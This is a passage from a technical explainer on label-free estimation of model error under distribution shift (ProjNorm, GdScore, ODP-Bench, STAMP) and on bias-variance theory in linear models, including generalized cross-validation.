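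ProjNorm and GdScore are related because the gradient sets the length and direction of the first training step. ProjNorm measures how far apart two networks are after hundreds of steps, while GdScore measures the size of the classifier's gradient at the start.

If a classifier is 90% confident in its answer and we use that answer as the pseudo-label, the gradient is small even if the answer is wrong. Xie and colleagues therefore use the classifier's answer only when its confidence is above 0.5, and otherwise choose a class at random. A random label usually conflicts with the prediction and produces a larger gradient. For a ResNet18 on Office-31, another collection with several styles, using random labels this way raised R² from 0.495 to 0.667.

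GdScore was up to 80% faster than ProjNorm on average. Its R² was 0.84 on Office-Home, and on Office-31 it averaged 0.61 against 0.16 for ProjNorm. The GdScore and MaNo papers report the same ProjNorm figures on the datasets they share, and several people worked on both, so these figures don't independently confirm ProjNorm's failure.

Confident predictions produce small gradients, so GdScore depends heavily on the classifier's confidence. Like output-based methods, it should do poorly when the classifier is confident but wrong. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a model with well-calibrated confidence.

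### Ranking models instead of datasets

All these experiments are about predicting which data a given model will do badly on. A user with many models and one new dataset instead needs to choose the best model. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *ODP-Bench*. Their group is based mainly at Tsinghua University and shares no members with the Berkeley group.

A score that shows which images are harder for a given network can fail to show which of two networks is more accurate. Suppose network A has an average confidence of 0.95 on clear images and 0.80 on foggy ones, with errors of 10% and 40%. Network B has confidences of 0.85 and 0.70, with errors of 5% and 30%. Both networks are less confident on the foggy images, where they make more mistakes. But on those images A is more confident than B and has the higher error, so choosing the more confident network would select the worse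 one.

The Tsinghua group collected 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets and used them to test ten methods. For each dataset, they calculated the rank correlation between a method's scores and the models' true accuracies, and called the method effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

Nine of the ten methods were effective on CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C. The tenth, MDE, had strong negative correlations, which suggests that its score is just reversed. On the most severe corruptions of ImageNet, only four methods were effective. Among natural shifts, nine methods were effective on NICO++, where the image backgrounds change, but only two were effective on DomainNet and none on wildlife photographs from new camera locations.

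Subpopulation shifts were the hardest. Their test sets contained only a group on which models tend to do badly. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, most blond people in the training data are women, so models learn to use sex as a clue to hair colour and classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. No method worked on CelebA, and only one method worked on each of the other two datasets of this type. Output-based methods had done well on subpopulation shifts in the MaNo comparison, but those datasets did not isolate a group for which a learned clue is misleading.

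MaNo ranked models much less accurately on PACS than its earlier results might suggest, with a rank correlation of 0.489. ATC did well overall, but its correlation on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, was only 0.052.

Yu, Li and colleagues left out three methods that require additional training, including ProjNorm, so their benchmark provides no direct evidence about it. ProjNorm would also be awkward to use for this problem, because networks of different designs have different numbers of parameters and there is no obvious way to compare parameter distances across designs.

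A newer method, *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026), ranks models without data from the place where they will be used. It compares a model's outputs on pairs of images from the model's original source. Some pairs match, such as two X-rays of the same patient or two photographs of the same class, and others are random. STAMP divides the average squared difference between outputs for matching pairs by the average for random pairs, then subtracts the result from one. Averages of 0.1 and 0.5, for example, give a score of 0.8. A high score means the outputs depend more on what the image shows than on incidental details.

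Across 44 chest X-ray models, the score's rank correlation with performance was between 0.844 and 0.855 on data from three outside sources. It was 0.311 on a fourth source, which covers only pneumonia, and rose to 0.663 when Mahbub and Biswas calculated the score for pneumonia alone. A labelled test on the original data had a slightly higher average correlation than the score, 0.727 against 0.715.

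STAMP is more convincing for 27 ImageNet models, where its correlations on five shifted datasets ranged from 0.905 to 0.984. Much of the relation remained after Mahbub and Biswas allowed for the models' ordinary ImageNet accuracy. Because the score never uses the new data, it is the same for every shift. It can help someone choose a model, but it can't be used to detect when new images are harder. Mahbub and Biswas did not test ProjNorm.

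### Other recent methods and language models

Two other papers from 2026 use evidence beyond the classifier's own outputs. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* adds a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data, as a second source of guidance. *Learning to Evaluate* describes an evaluator trained on many distribution shifts, each paired with the resulting accuracy. The evaluator can adapt to a new model after a few training steps, but these need some labelled data.

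*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tested a method that uses the class frequencies of the training data as its reference. The method was less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the detector's predictions, and most of its estimates were within ten percentage points of the true error.

These methods still need assumptions about what has changed. Many require the relation between inputs and labels to stay the same, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. In practice, the population and the data quality may change at the same time, for example when a hospital begins to treat different patients and also replaces a scanner.

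There is less evidence on language. The 2022 tests used classifiers with three possible answers. ODP-Bench includes two text datasets, product reviews and online comments, on which ATC reached rank correlations of 0.749 and 0.806. For large language models, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) applies four label-free measures of how much prompts differ and reports substantial shifts over time, between groups of users and between regions. Estimating an error rate from these measures would require calibrating them on prompts with known results, as it does for ProjNorm.

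## What linear models prove about both questions

The experiments did not explain why variance rises and then falls as networks get wider, or why a distance between parameters should follow the error rate. The group looked for explanations in linear models, whose predictions are weighted sums of the inputs. These are much simpler than real networks, but we can calculate their bias, variance and error exactly.

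### Why variance peaks in a two-layer linear network

Yang and colleagues used inputs x with d random entries and gave each the exact label y = θ*·x, where θ* is a list of d true weights. Their network multiplies x by a random p × d matrix W to get p hidden units, then takes a weighted sum of those units. Training leaves W fixed and sets the p output weights by ridge regression, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The group let the number of training examples n grow faster than d and kept the ratio γ = p/d fixed.

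Suppose that p is at most d and the penalty is negligible. For any output weights, the network's overall weights on the inputs are a linear combination of the p rows of W. The true weights θ* are usually not such a combination, so with plenty of data, training finds the closest one, which is the projection of θ* onto the p-dimensional subspace spanned by the rows.

The rest follows from symmetry, because the random subspace is equally likely to have any orientation. We scale error so that a model that always predicts zero has a risk of 1.

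- The shadow keeps, on average, a share γ of the squared length of θ*. The risk is the share it loses, 1 − γ.
- Averaged over many random first layers, the shadow is γθ*. It falls short of θ* by (1 − γ)θ*, so the squared bias is (1 − γ)².
- The variance is the difference between the two, (1 − γ) − (1 − γ)² = γ(1 − γ).

| γ = p/d | Squared bias | Variance | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 | 0.75 |
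| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Variance peaks at p = d/2 hidden units. With no hidden units, every network predicts zero, and with d hidden units, every network recovers θ* exactly, so the networks' predictions can differ only in between.

In this limit the variance comes entirely from the random first layer. The proof by Yang and colleagues relies on the fact that when n is far above d, the training inputs cover all directions evenly, so the particular sample no longer matters. Two networks with the same W and different training sets would make identical predictions. The group's definition of variance refers to a different source of randomness, the drawing of fresh training sets.

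The theorem also doesn't produce double descent. The network can first fit its training data at p = d, the interpolation threshold, so the variance peaks halfway to that threshold while the risk falls in a straight line. Yang and colleagues also plotted cases with less data, where n was between 0.15d and 1.5d. Bias still fell and variance still had one peak, but at small n the risk also had a hump.

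They conjectured that regularization lowers the variance in wide networks. Their linear model, where the regularization is a ridge penalty, gives this little support, because the variance falls to zero at p = d with almost no penalty. For p < d, a small penalty λ₀ (scaled to the amount of data) lowers the variance by about 2γλ₀ and raises the squared bias by the same amount, which moves the variance peak to γ = ½ − λ₀. At p = d, the penalty increases the variance, from zero to 0.083 when λ₀ = 0.1. Regularization may matter more when data are scarce or labels are noisy, cases the theorem does not cover.

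### Fixed and random design

In 2019, Mei and Montanari analysed a similar network with a non-linear hidden layer and found that both bias and variance could peak. Yang and colleagues traced the difference to what each analysis holds fixed. They used a random design, in which every repetition draws a whole new training set. In a fixed design, the training inputs stay the same and only the noise in their labels changes.

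The 2020 paper contradicts itself about which design has the larger variance. Its second section gives the larger variance to the random design, and its fifth section gives it to the fixed design. The law of total variance settles the matter. For a prediction f and training inputs X,

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(f)}_{\text{random design}}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(f\mid X)\big]}_{\text{fixed design, averaged over }X}+\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f\mid X]\big)$$

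The last term can't be negative, so the second section is right that the random design has at least as much variance as the fixed design has on average. The average risk is the same in both, so the fixed design must have at least as much bias on average.

For example, suppose the correct answer is 1 and two sets of training inputs are equally likely. With the first set, predictions average 0.8 and have a variance of 0.01. With the second, they average 0.4 and have a variance of 0.03. In the fixed design, the average variance is 0.02 and the average squared bias is (0.04 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.20. In the random design, the overall average is 0.6, so the squared bias is 0.16. The variance is 0.02 plus the variance between the two averages, which is 0.04, for a total of 0.06. The risk is 0.22 in both designs.

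Mei and Montanari's bias curve peaks near the interpolation threshold because predictions there depend heavily on which training inputs the model received. Under a fixed design, that sensitivity is part of the bias, whereas a random design includes it in the variance.

### Splitting variance by source

Even in a random design, variance mixes several kinds of randomness. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, separated the contributions of the training sample, the random initial weights and the label noise. Without label noise, the variance has three parts:

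$$\text{Variance}=V_W+V_X+V_{WX}$$

V_W is the variance due to the initial weights, which remains after averaging predictions over training sets. V_X is the variance due to the training set, which remains after averaging over initial weights. V_WX is the rest of the variance, which comes from the interaction between the two.

An interaction can account for all of the variance. Suppose two sets of initial weights, A and B, and two training sets give these predictions for one test input:

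| | Training set 1 | Training set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Weights B | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Every row and column averages 0.7, so V_W and V_X are both zero, but the variance is 0.04. Averaging over either the weights or the training sets removes this variance.

Adlam and Pennington calculated the parts of the error for regression on random features. Bias fell steadily as width increased, as in the 2020 experiments. At the interpolation threshold, the interaction term could grow without limit, even when the labels had no noise.

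Yang and colleagues' account of double descent as falling bias plus a hump in variance still holds under this finer analysis. But their theorem doesn't explain the peak in double descent, which comes from V_WX, a term that is zero in the theorem's limit. The hump in the theorem, at p = d/2, comes entirely from V_W. Their experiments can't separate V_W from V_WX, because the networks in each pair learned from different images and, unless the group fixed the random seed, also started from different weights. Training several networks from different starting weights on each half of the data would have separated the sources of variance.

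### A linear version of Projection Norm

For their second question, Yu and colleagues considered a linear model with many more weights than training examples. Many weight vectors then fit the training data perfectly, and gradient descent that starts from zero finds the shortest one. The fitted weights are θ̂ = Pθ*, where θ* is the vector of true weights and P is the projection onto the span of the training inputs. The model learns the true weights within that span and has zero weight in every direction orthogonal to it.

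The linear Projection Norm repeats this step on the test inputs, with the model's own predictions as pseudo-labels. The result is P̃θ̂, where P̃ projects onto the directions that the test inputs cover. The score is the distance between the two:

$$\text{ProjNorm}_{\text{lin}}=\|\hat\theta-\tilde P\hat\theta\|_2$$

A case with two weights shows why this can help. Let the true weights be (1, 1), and let all training inputs lie on the first axis, so that the model learns (1, 0). For the test point (1, σ), the correct answer is 1 + σ but the model predicts 1, so its squared error is σ². The prediction doesn't depend on σ, so no method based only on outputs can detect the growing error. Projecting (1, 0) onto the direction of (1, σ) moves it by a distance of σ/√(1 + σ²), which is the score.

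| σ | Model's output | Squared error | Linear ProjNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1 | 9 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 0.995 |

The score rises with the error but levels off at 1, so it can't distinguish between severe shifts. This matters less for classification, where error rates also level off. Yu and colleagues simulated a two-class version with 1,500 input dimensions, 500 of which varied only in the test data. As σ grew, the test error and the linear score both rose, while average confidence stayed flat.

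Steinhardt gave the same reason for the method in a 2022 summary of the group's work, *early 2022 paper round up part 2*, writing that most other scores miss changes in directions the training data do not cover.

The score works badly in the opposite case, where the training inputs cover both axes and the test inputs cover only the first. The model learns (1, 1) and makes no errors, but the score is the distance from (1, 1) to (1, 0), which is 1. This may be why ProjNorm overpredicted error when each test set contained only some of the classes.

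### The bound and its assumptions

Yu and colleagues proved that the squared score limits the test loss from both sides, under three assumptions:

1. The same true weights θ* give the correct labels, without noise, for both the training and the test data.
2. The projections of θ* onto the training directions and onto the test directions have equal length, ‖Pθ*‖ = ‖P̃θ*‖.
3. The k directions in which the data vary most span the same subspace in both sets, and the remaining training directions are at right angles to the remaining test directions.

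Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₘ be the eigenvalues of the test covariance matrix X̃ᵀX̃/m, which measure how much the m test inputs vary along each of their main directions. Then

$$\lambda_m\;\le\;\frac{\text{TestLoss}}{\text{ProjNorm}_{\text{lin}}^2}\;\le\;\lambda_{k+1}$$

Yu and colleagues' preprint and ICML paper both divide the two limits by m as well, which is a slip. Their proof uses the eigenvalues of X̃ᵀX̃, which do need to be divided by m, but the statement defines them as the eigenvalues of X̃ᵀX̃/m, which already include that division. We can check this by duplicating every test point, which leaves the loss, the score and the covariance matrix unchanged but halves the printed upper limit.

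The loss depends on the part of θ* in directions that only the test data cover, since the model has learned nothing there. The score measures the part of θ* in directions that only the training data cover. Only the second assumption, that the two projections of θ* are equally long, links these quantities in the proof. Both projections include the part of θ* in the k common directions, so the remaining parts must also be equally long.

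The first assumption is weak, because when a model has more weights than there are training and test examples combined, some θ* will usually fit any labels, even wrong ones. But fitting contradictory labels on similar inputs requires very large weights, so such cases would tend to violate the second assumption.

To check the last two assumptions on CIFAR10, Yu and colleagues replaced a pretrained ResNet18 with a linear approximation. They represented each image by the gradient of the network's output, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each parameter. They kept a random 500,000 of the gradient's 11.2 million entries and used 5,000 images from each dataset.

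The two projections differed in length by less than a factor of two on most corrupted sets, but the bound can magnify this difference. For example, if the lengths are 1 and 2 and the common part has length 0.8, the leftover squared lengths are 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 and 4 − 0.64 = 3.36, so the true upper limit is more than nine times the one in the bound.

The third assumption roughly held. The first 200 or so main directions of the clean images matched those of the corrupted images well, while later pairs were closer to perpendicular. But the group's plot shows this for snow at its mildest severity, where we would expect good agreement.

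Even if all three assumptions hold, the two limits can be far apart. If the eigenvalues were proportional to 1/rank, λ₂₀₁ would be about 25 times λ₅₀₀₀. The eigenvalues also differ between test sets, so the bound doesn't guarantee that a higher score means a higher loss.

The linear score worked better in practice than the bound suggests. Computed on the gradient features, it predicted the actual fine-tuned ResNet18's errors on corrupted images with an R² of 0.914, below the 0.962 of full ProjNorm but above every competing method for that network. The linear model seems to explain much of why ProjNorm works on corruptions, even though the proof's assumptions hold only approximately.

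### Predicting error from the training data alone

In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) used gradient features to study the first question, why models with far more parameters than examples still predict well. They fitted ridge regressions to features from four sizes of ResNet, with either random or pretrained weights, on five image datasets. Then they tested which theories could predict the risk from the training data alone.

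These linear models are simpler than the networks they come from, but they perform fairly well. The table gives test error for pretrained networks.

| Dataset and network | Regression on last layer | Regression on gradient features | Fine-tuned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, ResNet-18 | 14.0% | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Flowers-102, ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR100, ResNet-34 | 33.9% | 19.0% | 15.9% |
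| Food-101, ResNet-101 | 33.7% | 21.3% | 15.3% |

Many theories bound the risk by the length of the fitted weight vector β̂ divided by √N, where N is the number of training examples. The idea is that short weight vectors describe simple functions. For features from a random ResNet-18 on Fashion-MNIST, this ratio, and therefore the bound, rose as the group added data, even though the true risk fell. The group found the same pattern for other networks and datasets.

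The result also matters for ProjNorm, which compares the weight vectors of two models. If the length of a weight vector depends so strongly on the number of training examples, both models should be trained on the same number. The default version of ProjNorm does this by training its reference model on as many examples as there are test inputs.

An older formula succeeded where the bounds failed. Craven and Wahba had introduced generalized cross-validation (GCV) in 1978. It multiplies the training loss by a correction for how closely the model can fit its data:

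$$\text{GCV}_\lambda=\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\hat\lambda_i}\right)^{-2}\times\text{training loss}$$

Here λ is the ridge penalty and λ̂ᵢ are the eigenvalues of the training covariance matrix. Each fraction is the share of the labels' variation along one direction that the model doesn't fit. Suppose λ = 1 and the four eigenvalues are 9, 4, 1 and 0.25. The fractions are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.4, so the correction is 1/0.4² = 6.25. A training loss of 0.02 then gives an estimated risk of 0.125. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the training loss also goes to zero and the correction grows without limit, but their product approaches a finite value. GCV can therefore give a useful estimate even for a model that fits its training data perfectly.

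Wei and colleagues found that GCV predicted the true risk accurately over a wide range of dataset sizes and penalties, for both random and pretrained networks. They also proved that GCV converges to the true risk whenever the features obey a local random matrix law. Roughly, this means that the regularized inverse of the training covariance matrix stays close to a fixed matrix even though the sample is random. Earlier proofs covered the limit in which the numbers of features and examples grow in a fixed ratio. Their proof bounds GCV's error for finite datasets and a wide range of ratios.

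The theory behind GCV also shows what determines the risk. If vᵢ are the main directions of the features, λᵢ their true eigenvalues and β the true weights, then

$$\text{risk}\approx\frac{\partial\kappa}{\partial\lambda}\,\kappa^2\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i\,(\beta\cdot v_i)^2}{(\kappa+\lambda_i)^2}$$

where κ is an effective penalty that depends on λ and N. Where λᵢ is far above κ, the model learns its share of the true function well, and where λᵢ is far below κ, it learns almost nothing. The risk is low when most of the true function lies along directions with large eigenvalues, which Wei and colleagues call good alignment.

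Pretraining helps because pretrained features align much better with the true function than random features do. Their eigenvalues fall more slowly than those of random features, which by itself would make learning harder. Steinhardt wrote in *early 2022 paper round up part 2* that he had first expected the eigenvalues to do the opposite. A count of parameters, such as p in the two-layer model, therefore isn't enough to predict a network's error on real data.

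GCV doesn't help with distribution shift because its formula doesn't use the test inputs. It gives the same estimate for clear photographs and foggy ones, and the proof assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. Exact results for shifted data exist in simpler settings. Yu and colleagues cite Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), who calculated the error of random-feature models under certain assumptions about the shift.
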